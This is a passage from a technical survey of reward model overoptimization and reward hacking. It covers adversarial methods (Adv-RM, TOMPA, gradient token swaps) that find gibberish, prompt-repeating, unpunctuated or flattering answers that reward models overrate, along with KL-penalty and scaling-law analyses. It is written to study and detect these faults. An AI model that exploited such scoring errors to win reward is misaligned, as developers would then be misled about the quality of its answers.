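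Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tried two approaches on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They first used gradients to choose up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition math problems. The search failed against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, where eight flawed solutions averaged 0.66 without extra tokens and 0.44 with 100 of them. But a small policy trained against the same reward model reached a perfect score of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. It had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

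The policy could change more of the answer than the token search could, though. A solution's score here is the score of its worst step, and the token search had to keep the flawed steps, while the policy could omit the solution entirely. Both approaches reached high scores against a smaller reward model from Skywork. The policy's advantage on the Qwen model probably came more from being able to choose the whole answer than from learning.

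### Using a second reward model to recognize bad answers

A policy trained only to raise the score may learn to write better answers. To find errors, the search also needs a way to identify bad answers, and paying people to judge every sampled answer would be too expensive. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model instead. If the two reward models disagree strongly about an answer, it is probably unlike their training data, and at least one of the scores is wrong.

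Let *r*₁ be the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and *r*₂ the score from the other one, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy receives the reward

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold *T*(*x*) is the target's average score for the base policy's answers to the prompt. The weight λ is between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts for far more than a high score from the target. *C* is a 25-point penalty for answers that miss the threshold, meant to make them always worth less than answers that pass.

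The table uses four invented answers to show what each part of the formula does, with λ = 10 and a threshold of 0. Each of the last two columns changes one part of the formula.

| Answer | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | Full formula | Equal weights (λ = 1) | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Good, and the target is very enthusiastic | 5 | 1 | −5 | 4 | −5 |
| Bad, but only the second model scores it low | 0.5 | −3 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
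| Bad, and both models score it low | −3 | −4 | −28 | −28 | 37 |

The full formula gives its highest reward to the third answer, the only one on which the target makes a serious mistake. With equal weights, the good answer that the target scores highest gets the highest reward, because the two models score it differently. Without the threshold, the policy gets the highest reward for writing an answer that both models score very low, which reveals no error.

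Bukharin and colleagues tested the parts of their method using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labeled the data for two smaller reward models, which differed only in the order in which they saw the data. An attack counted as successful if the target model scored the answer above the base policy's average while the gold reward scored it nearly two standard deviations below. On the training prompts, the full method succeeded 92.9% of the time. The rate was 16.4% with equal weights and zero without the threshold. It was 73.3% without a further step that keeps only answers on which the models disagree unusually strongly. The paper doesn't specify whether each variant drops one part or also drops the parts listed before it, so each part's contribution is uncertain. On new prompts, the full method made four attempts per prompt and kept the one with the most disagreement,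 and it succeeded every time.

The same setting also tested whether disagreement indicates a bad answer. The correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05 among the base policy's ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacking policy's answers. So a developer learns little from small disagreements about normal text, but a very large disagreement is good evidence that something is wrong.

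### A different fault in each of three leading models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three public reward models that were among the best on RewardBench. The attacking policy started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the largest target had 340 billion parameters. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged larger sets. The table gives the share of pairs in which the target scored the attacking policy's answer higher and the judge considered it worse.

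| Target | Fault | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Fifty pairs are too few to distinguish 83% from 79%. The 24% from Llama 405B is lower partly because a language-model judge had to choose the same answer in both orders of presentation, so any indecision counted as a failed attack. Bukharin and colleagues add that language models may overrate the same answers as the reward model does. If so, a developer who relied on such a judge would miss most of the errors that people see in the 70-billion-parameter model.

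For comparison, replacing words with synonyms succeeded in 13% to 20% of the pairs judged by people, and training an ordinary policy too long against the same targets succeeded in 18% to 24%. The synonym rate is much lower than the 95% for gradient-guided swaps, but the tests differ. A synonym barely changes the meaning, so people seldom find the new version worse than the original. The gradient-guided swaps could use any token and started from answers already labeled as worse.

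The attacking policy found all three faults without any hint from a person about where to look. The faults are simple. Anyone could test a reward model on answers without punctuation in an afternoon, if they thought to try it.

Attacks trained on one target mostly didn't work on the others. Those on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and there was no transfer between the two Nemotron models. The method partly explains this result, so it doesn't establish that every reward model has its own faults. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model served as the second model in the attacks on the other two, so training favored answers that it scored low, and those answers were unlikely to get high scores from it. The attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model are a fairer test of transfer because they used an unreleased model as the second model.

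### Faults that both models share

Adv-RM can't find a fault that both reward models share, and its reward steers the policy away from such faults. Suppose both models give the padded answer about dense bread 2.6 and the good answer 2.0. At λ = 10, the padded answer gets a reward of −23.4 and the good one gets −18, so training makes padding less likely. But shared faults matter most to a developer who uses several reward models as a safeguard.

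Shared faults are probably common, because many reward models learn from the same data. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, name two likely examples: agreeing with a user who is wrong and writing code that games its tests. They replace the second reward model with a classifier that uses the target's internal state to estimate whether an answer is good or exploits an error. The attacking policy's reward is the target's score plus a term that falls steeply when the classifier detects an exploit. They train the classifier on the policy's latest answers.

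This design has a problem similar to that of equal weights. When Beigi and colleagues instead multiplied the score by the classifier's estimate, the yield of verified exploits fell from 71% to 44%. Good answers also get a high score and a high estimate, so the policy drifted toward writing them.

When there is a reference solution, a second reward model or classifier is unnecessary. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a language model to corrupt correct steps in math solutions. A program compares each altered step with the reference, and the language model earns a point only if the step is wrong and the process reward model accepts it. This method can uncover faults that every reward model shares, but it doesn't work for open-ended questions.

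A simpler approach is to start from a policy that already gives bad answers. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) train such a policy on preference data with the labels reversed. As it writes, they steer it toward high scores by choosing among its most likely next tokens according to the reward model's score for the text so far. They also steer a well-behaved policy toward low scores to find good answers that the reward model underrates, whereas Adv-RM looks only for bad answers with high scores. Their method needs no reinforcement learning, but it relies on scores for unfinished answers, which only roughly predict the scores of the finished ones. It also assumes that the starting policy's answers stay bad (or good) under this steering, which Pathmanathan and Huang checked using two language models as judges.

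### Searching outside natural language

At the start of training, Adv-RM's policy samples almost only readable text. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a policy samples, so the policy has practically no chance of learning to write pure gibberish. *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with a method called Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA).

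Normally, software turns the policy's tokens into text, and the reward model's tokenizer splits that text into tokens again. TOMPA instead replaces each token the policy writes with a different one, according to a fixed rule. One rule, identity mapping, takes the token's number in the policy's vocabulary and looks it up in the reward model's vocabulary, where it usually stands for something else. The other, random permutation, uses a single random shuffle of the vocabulary throughout training.

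If the rule turns "the" into "}}" and "dough" into "Concat", for example, an ordinary sentence about dough reaches the reward model as gibberish, and the policy can produce more "}}" by writing "the" more often. A fluent language model can therefore generate strings that it would almost never write directly. Training samples eight answers per prompt and needs only their scores from the reward model.

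Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and tested on 100 others, with eight answers to each. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model in the RewardBench 2 paper. They also targeted a Qwen-based model from the same series. In the table, the success rate is the share of individual answers that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

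| Answers | Llama-based model: average score | Success rate | Qwen-based model: average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random permutation | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The string found with random permutation repeats "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. The Llama-based model gave it 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. On average, the gibberish scored 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that wide means people would prefer GPT-5's answer about four times in a trillion.

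### Why the random tokens matter

The reward model scores typical gibberish low. On the Llama-based model, random tokens averaged 21 points less than GPT-5's answers, and none of them won a comparison. This is evidence that the reward model doesn't just give arbitrary scores, many of them high, to any strange text it never saw in training. The high-scoring strings are rare exceptions that took a search to find, and a developer who tested only random strings would probably miss them.

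The training run with random permutation supports this. Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18, lower than random tokens, and about 1% of it outscored GPT-5. The shuffle stayed the same throughout, so the 62-point rise came entirely from changes in what the policy wrote.

This reward model may overrate long repetitive text in general. The random-token baseline doesn't rule this out, because its strings don't repeat a few fragments the way TOMPA's do. Scoring a few random tokens repeated to the same length would test this.

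### High scores only at full length

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the strings from the identity-mapping run at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the resulting pieces. The shortest pieces had negative scores on average. Scores for longer pieces rose slightly above zero and fluctuated without a clear trend, and every piece of up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 average of 17.5. The average jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to more than 30 at the full 2,048.

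They reasonably conclude that the extreme scores depend on length, but cutting a string short also removes its ending, and a reward model usually calculates its score from its internal state at the last token. The policy was trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens, so it may have learned an ending that works only at that position. Removing 256 tokens from the middle instead would help to separate the effect of length from that of the ending.

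In either case, a search over short strings would have missed this, and swapping tokens could not have helped because it never makes a string longer.

### What the searches reveal about the maximum

The three kinds of search differ in what they can write, what they need and how anyone knows that the result is bad.

| | Token swaps (GCG) | Adv-RM | TOMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Any string of a fixed length | Text the policy is likely to sample, mostly readable | Strings of up to 2,048 tokens, almost all gibberish |
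| Feedback | The target's gradients and scores | Scores from the target and a second reward model | The target's scores |
| Sign that an answer is bad | A person has to check | A very low score from the second model | It is unreadable |

TOMPA does not need a second reward model because its strings are almost certainly not good answers. A policy could in principle learn to undo the shuffle and send the reward model sensible English, but it would have to discover by trial and error which meaningless sequence turns into which word.

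Adv-RM shows little about how high the scores can go, because its reward isn't designed to find the highest one. Once an answer passes the threshold, lowering the second model's score by one point increases the reward as much as raising the target's score by about ten. The target scores the resulting bad answer above the base policy's average, but much higher scores may exist. Adv-RM does show that a language model can learn to write text that causes these scoring errors, which makes them more relevant to ordinary training than TOMPA's strings.

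TOMPA tries to maximize the target's score, so its results give a lower bound on the maximum. On the Llama-based model, the highest score among strings of up to about 2,000 tokens is at least 43.8 on an average prompt, and it could be far higher. With identity mapping, the lowest and highest of the eight scores for each prompt averaged 32.2 and 35.0. Scores that close together show only that one training run had settled on one kind of string, but they would have looked much like the maximum if Zhang and colleagues hadn't also tried random permutation, which scored ten points higher. Identity mapping did better on the Qwen-based model, so neither rule is reliably stronger, and another shuffle might well lead to a higher score on either model.

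## How optimization moves a policy toward high-scoring answers

In the bread example, the KL penalty kept the trained policy away from the highest-scoring answer. In small examples like this, one can calculate exactly how an answer's score and initial probability affect its probability under the trained policy.

### The best policy under the training objective

The policy that maximizes the training objective has a known formula, which appeared above as a way to turn two language models into a reward. It takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the expected score minus the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers:

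$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big].$$

Since *r*(*y*) is the same as β log *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β), the two terms combine into one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\Big].$$

The numerators of this fraction don't add up to 1 over all answers. Call their sum *Z* and divide by it, which gives a proper policy:

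$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term β log *Z* is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the full algebra, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

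Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula has the form of a Bayesian update. The base policy is the prior, and the factor *e*^(*r*/β) is the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or divides it among several if they tie. They call this "distribution collapse" and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward.

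### An example with three answers

Suppose a base policy gives a good answer with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1. Once in a trillion tries, it gives a certain string of gibberish. The reward model scores the three answers 1, 2 and 10. The table shows how often the best policy gives each answer, and how far that policy is from the base policy.

| β | Good (score 1) | Flattering (score 2) | Gibberish (score 10) | KL divergence (nats) |
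|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.0000007% | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 57.4% | 0.3% | 0.7 |
| 0.35 | 32.3% | 62.4% | 5.3% | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 6.3% | 19.5% | 74.3% | 20.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 27.6 |

The good answer starts out nine times as likely as the flattering one, which scores one point more. The two become equally likely when *e*^(1/β) is 9, at a β of about 0.46. The flattering answer starts out 10¹¹ times as likely as the gibberish, which scores eight points more, and those two become equally likely at a β of about 0.32. So the good answer is the most likely of the three when β is above 0.46, the flattering one when β is between 0.32 and 0.46, and the gibberish when β is below 0.32.

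The gibberish scores highest at every β, but that alone determines the policy only in the limit as β goes to zero. At any other β, the most likely answer is the one with the highest value of *r* + β log π₀, so a rarer answer needs β extra points of score to offset each nat of lower log-probability under π₀. The policy can change abruptly as β falls. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the share of gibberish answers from 0.3% to 75%.

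The size of the highest score also matters. If the gibberish scored 20 instead of 10, it would overtake the good answer at a β of about 0.69, and the flattering answer would never lead. The number of such strings matters too, because a reward model that overrates one string probably overrates similar ones. A million such strings, each scoring 10, would together overtake the good answer at a β of about 0.66.

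### Best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. In the example, it returns the good answer only if all *n* draws are good, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ. This probability is 53% for six draws and 48% for seven, so the flattering answer becomes the most likely result at *n* = 7. Best-of-n returns the gibberish about half the time at *n* = 700 billion and 63% of the time at a trillion. These figures would be the same if the gibberish scored 2.1 instead of 10, because it would still outscore the other two answers.

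The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The derivation places each answer on a scale from 0 to 1 by the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. If each answer has a low probability, one draw lands uniformly on this scale, and the best of *n* draws lands at *u* with density *n u*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*, over best-of-*n* draws. The average of log *u* is −1/*n*, so the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

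*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. The formula is accurate when the *n* draws are almost certain to differ from one another, as they usually do with long answers, but it can be far too high when a few answers are common. In the paper's simplest case, a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large *n* is. In the three-answer example, the formula gives 5.9 nats at *n* = 1,000, but the true figure is 2.3. By then, best-of-n returns the flattering answer practically every time, and more draws change nothing until *n* reaches the billions.

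### Why training can miss the best policy

Reinforcement learning has to find high-scoring answers by sampling them. At β = 0.3, the best policy in the example gives the gibberish three times in four, but a training run that samples a million answers has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of sampling it even once. If the gibberish is never sampled, the policy will settle at about 24% good answers and 76% flattering ones, the best mix of those two. *MInTRL* (2026) makes the general point that, with a limited number of samples, training behaves as if the reward covered only the answers the policy is likely to produce.

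A real language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so training on common answers can also make a rare one more likely. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens, using questions with checkable answers, mostly in math, logic and coding. They let models try each question hundreds or thousands of times, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted the questions that each model solved at least once. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, and its base model both solved 2,388 questions. The trained model also solved 48 that the base model never did, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had.

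Training still helped a great deal on single attempts. On a hard graph-coloring task, an earlier ProRL model had a 96% success rate, compared with 12% for the base model, though both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. These runs rewarded correct answers. If exploits behave the same way, training will mostly amplify the ones that the base policy already produces occasionally.

A policy can also lose a high-scoring answer that it gave quite often at the start. Suppose it gives an excellent answer (score 1) one time in six, a decent one (0.9) four times in six and a useless one (0) one time in six. In the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every answer, training changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. That product is 0.04 for the excellent answer and 0.09 for the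 decent one. The decent answer's number rises faster because that answer is more common, and the excellent answer's probability falls.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that basic policy gradient training can make a policy lose its best answer while the average reward keeps rising. In the paper's constructed example, the base policy gives the best answer at least one time in six, so best-of-n would find it in a few draws. Training makes that answer's probability exponentially small, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, so unlucky sampling isn't the cause. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it either, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve also lets it lose the best answer.

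Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and regularly reset its reference point to the latest policy. If each round reaches its optimum, *t* rounds at a given β produce the same policy as a single round at β/*t*. This is a drawback when the reward is flawed. In the three-answer example, three rounds at β = 1 would raise the probability of gibberish to 15%, and a fourth would raise it to 99.9%, although each round's penalty looks safe by itself. Huang and colleagues assume that the reward is the real goal, so they count reaching its maximum as a success.

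### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of overoptimization in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 series. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both rewards. The gold reward typically rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

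$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constant *a* determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *b* determines how soon it starts to fall. Both constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and the gain falls to zero at twice that *d*, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula, though the KL divergence increased only from about 6 to 10 nats over that range.

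Larger proxies gave higher peaks. Policy size hardly affected where the peak was, at least in a comparison of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence of 10 nats does not mean the same optimization pressure in both. The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward.

In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

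Gao and colleagues discuss two explanations for the gap between the rewards. In the first, the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise. Picking the highest-scoring answers then partly selects for high noise, so the gold reward rises less than the proxy reward. For example, if the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance, the gold reward rises by half as much. But it never falls, so noise of this kind can't explain the downturn. The second explanation is that optimization produces answers unlike the training data, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the decline.

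The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods. As the KL divergence grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL penalty often peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data.

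### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no simple formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues supply one. They prove, for a simplified model of training, that the gain in gold reward over the base policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across possible answers, *K* is the limit on the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. In this model, gold rewards follow a bell curve, independently for each answer, and the base policy chooses answers without regard to quality.

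The proof sets two separate limits. For the first, a standard inequality about KL divergence shows that the gain is at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for every positive *t*. Choosing *t* to minimize this bound gives σ√(2*K*). Intuitively, *K* nats are enough to pick the best of about *e*ᴷ random answers, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log *N*) above the average.

The second limit comes from the number of answers in the data. The *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about any other answer, so the policy gains nothing on average by choosing one. It can't do better than the best of those 2*pM* answers, which gives the same expression with log(1 + 2*pM*) in place of *K*.

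Suppose *M* is 300,000 and *p* is one in a thousand. Then log(1 + 2*pM*) is 6.4, and the gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations. Allowing more than 6.4 nats of divergence doesn't raise this limit. Doubling the data raises it by only 5%, and doubling the limit would take about 65 trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing *K* in step with the logarithm of *pM*. They also show that with well-chosen comparisons, the gain can come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when *K* and *M* are large.

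To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any *n*. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation across ten amounts of data, compared with 80% for a curve in √*M* and 57% for a straight line in *M*.

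| Proxy | Labels | √log *M* | log *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| 4 billion, reweighted answers | Exact | 97.0% | 96.3% |

The experiments clearly show that returns diminish, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log *M* only doubles, and over that range a curve in log *M* looks almost the same as one in √log *M*. The difference was statistically significant for the larger proxies with exact labels but not for the smallest. The researchers also increased *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit may come from more varied prompts as much as from more comparisons. As a stand-in for reinforcement learning, they reweighted the sampled answers by *e*^(*r*/β), following the formula for the best policy, rather than training any policies.

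The theory limits how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't predict how much the policy can lose. In the theory's model, an answer unlike any in the data is average in quality, so choosing one by mistake does no harm. But a string that an optimizer finds by pushing up the proxy reward may be far worse than average.

### Errors with heavy tails

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how quickly scoring errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the gold reward and an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, for which the probability of exceeding a value *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

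With a heavy-tailed error, some policies earn as much proxy reward as one likes while staying as close as one likes to the base policy. To construct one, choose a high threshold *t* and make answers that score above it occur with probability *c*/*t*. This adds at least about *c* points to the average score. The cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score}>t)}.$$

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as *t* rises. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³, with a light tail, where it is *e*⁻ᵗ, both for *c* = 10.

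| Threshold *t* | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy gives a vastly overrated answer once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average proxy reward is about 15 points higher, but its true quality is almost unchanged and the penalty for the difference is tiny. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Training on sampled answers would have trouble finding the policy in the last row, because the base policy gives such overrated answers only once in 10¹⁸ tries.

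Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of the gold reward, weakening the penalty raises the gold reward without limit, provided the gold reward itself has no upper bound. Light tails and independence both matter. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average and makes errors only on mediocre answers. These errors have light tails, but the highest scores still go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive, so strong optimization produces answers of only average quality.

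To see which case applies in practice, they examined two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also used a faster version of GCG to search for high-scoring strings. The best string it found for Starling scored 2.2, less than three points above the average for the Llama model's answers, and the probability of the Llama model writing that string was about *e*⁻¹³⁴⁰.

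Giving that string 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points and move the policy 13 nats of KL divergence away from the base policy. Picking the best of more than a million ordinary answers would move it no further. The training objective would be higher for always giving the string than for staying with the base policy only if β were below about 0.002.

These results suggest that heavy tails weren't a problem for these two models, but the evidence is limited. A sample of 16,000 answers contains little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and a search by token swaps can miss much higher scores. A reward model's scores can't strictly have a heavy tail, because it scores a finite number of strings, but the problem can still arise in practice if the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

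The finding doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't produce one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, because whatever makes a reward model greatly overrate an answer may also make the answer bad. This fits Gao and colleagues' account of rules that stop working on unfamiliar answers.

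### What very low scores do

Training pushes a policy away from the lowest-scoring answers. Under the formula for the best policy, if one answer scores *s* points less than another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of *e*^(*s*/β). The policy therefore learns to avoid answers with unfairly low scores rather than exploit them.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one names a minority group and scores half a point less for it. If the base policy gives each answer half the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the one that names the group only 0.7% of the time. Lowering its score further would make little difference because the answer is already so rare. An extremely low score for a string of code has practically no effect, since the policy never wrote that string anyway. Low scores therefore matter only for words that the policy often uses.

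If answering the prompt requires naming the group, every full answer loses the same half point, so the penalty cancels out when those answers are compared with each other. But an answer that avoids the question also avoids the penalty, which gives it an advantage over the full answers.

An extremely low score can also affect how training treats other answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common policy gradient method, takes each score in a group of sampled answers, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage, and training favors answers with a positive advantage. The table shows a group of eight in which seven answers score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

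| Score of the eighth answer | Its advantage | Advantage of the answer that scores 1 | Advantage of the answer that scores 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1.60 | 1.60 |
| −40 | −2.62 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 2.61 | −0.62 | −0.12 |

If one answer in the group scores −40, all seven ordinary answers have a positive advantage, and the gap between the best and worst of them shrinks to about an eighth of its size. The policy learns to avoid the terrible answer but learns little about which of the others is best. If an overrated answer scores 40 instead, all seven have a negative advantage, and the policy becomes less likely to produce even the best of them.

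*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is general. As one score in a group of eight becomes more extreme in either direction, its advantage approaches 2.65 in size. The other seven advantages all approach 0.38 with the opposite sign, so the differences between them vanish. The paper's method caps how much any one score can contribute.

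Another option is to skip the division by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved both quality and variety with a Bradley-Terry reward model, though its stated reason is that division magnifies noise when scores are close together. Omitting the division would also preserve the gaps between the ordinary answers in the example, but the −40 answer would have an advantage of −38.5 and could dominate the update.

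This distortion lasts only while the policy keeps giving the terrible answer, which training quickly discourages. The policy continues to avoid the answer afterward, and the KL penalty does little to prevent this. Completely dropping an answer that the policy gave half the time produces a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats, compared with 27.6 nats for moving to the gibberish in the three-answer example. Dropping an answer it gave 1% of the time produces 0.01 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.001 points.

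## Whether the extremes predict what trained policies exploit

A developer who has found a reward model's highest-scoring answers would like to know, before training a policy on that model, which fault the policy will pick up and after how much training. One can calculate both in the three-answer example, but for a real policy someone has to make a forecast and then train the policy to check it.

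A forecast is a hit if the search finds a specific fault in advance, and the trained policy then shows that fault more often than the base policy did and gives worse answers because of it. A forecast misses if the search finds a fault that the policy never picks up, which is a false alarm, or if the policy picks up a fault that the search didn't find. In the bread example, a search for the top score misses in both ways, because it returns the gibberish while training at β = 0.1 leads to padding.

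The predicted fault has to be specific because vague predictions are too easy to confirm. The gradient-guided search on GRM-Gemma2-2B returned strings with bold-text markers, emoji and phrases such as "This famous response WINS!" Someone could later read these as a warning about heavy formatting, flattery or self-praise. But most people who have used a chatbot could have guessed those faults, so a search is only worth running if it predicts faults better than guessing does.

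Nobody seems to have fully tested whether a reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers predict what trained policies exploit. Christian and colleagues don't report training any policies on the reward models they searched, and Zhang and colleagues trained policies only as attackers. The closest test is a comparison that Bukharin and colleagues made while testing their adversary.

### Over-trained policies compared with an adversary

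Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and checked how often the policies produced a bad answer that outscored a better one. In the synthetic setting, where a large reward model served as the gold reward, the best results came at 50 steps and training continued to 150. With real preference data, training continued to 240 steps. The table compares these policies with the adversary.

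| Target and judge | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic setting, training prompts | 8% | 99% |
| Synthetic setting, new prompts | 8% | 100% |
| The same, with the stricter criterion | 1% | 100% |
| Skywork 27B, judged by people | 20% | 100% |
| Nemotron 70B, judged by people | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B, judged by people | 18% | 79% |

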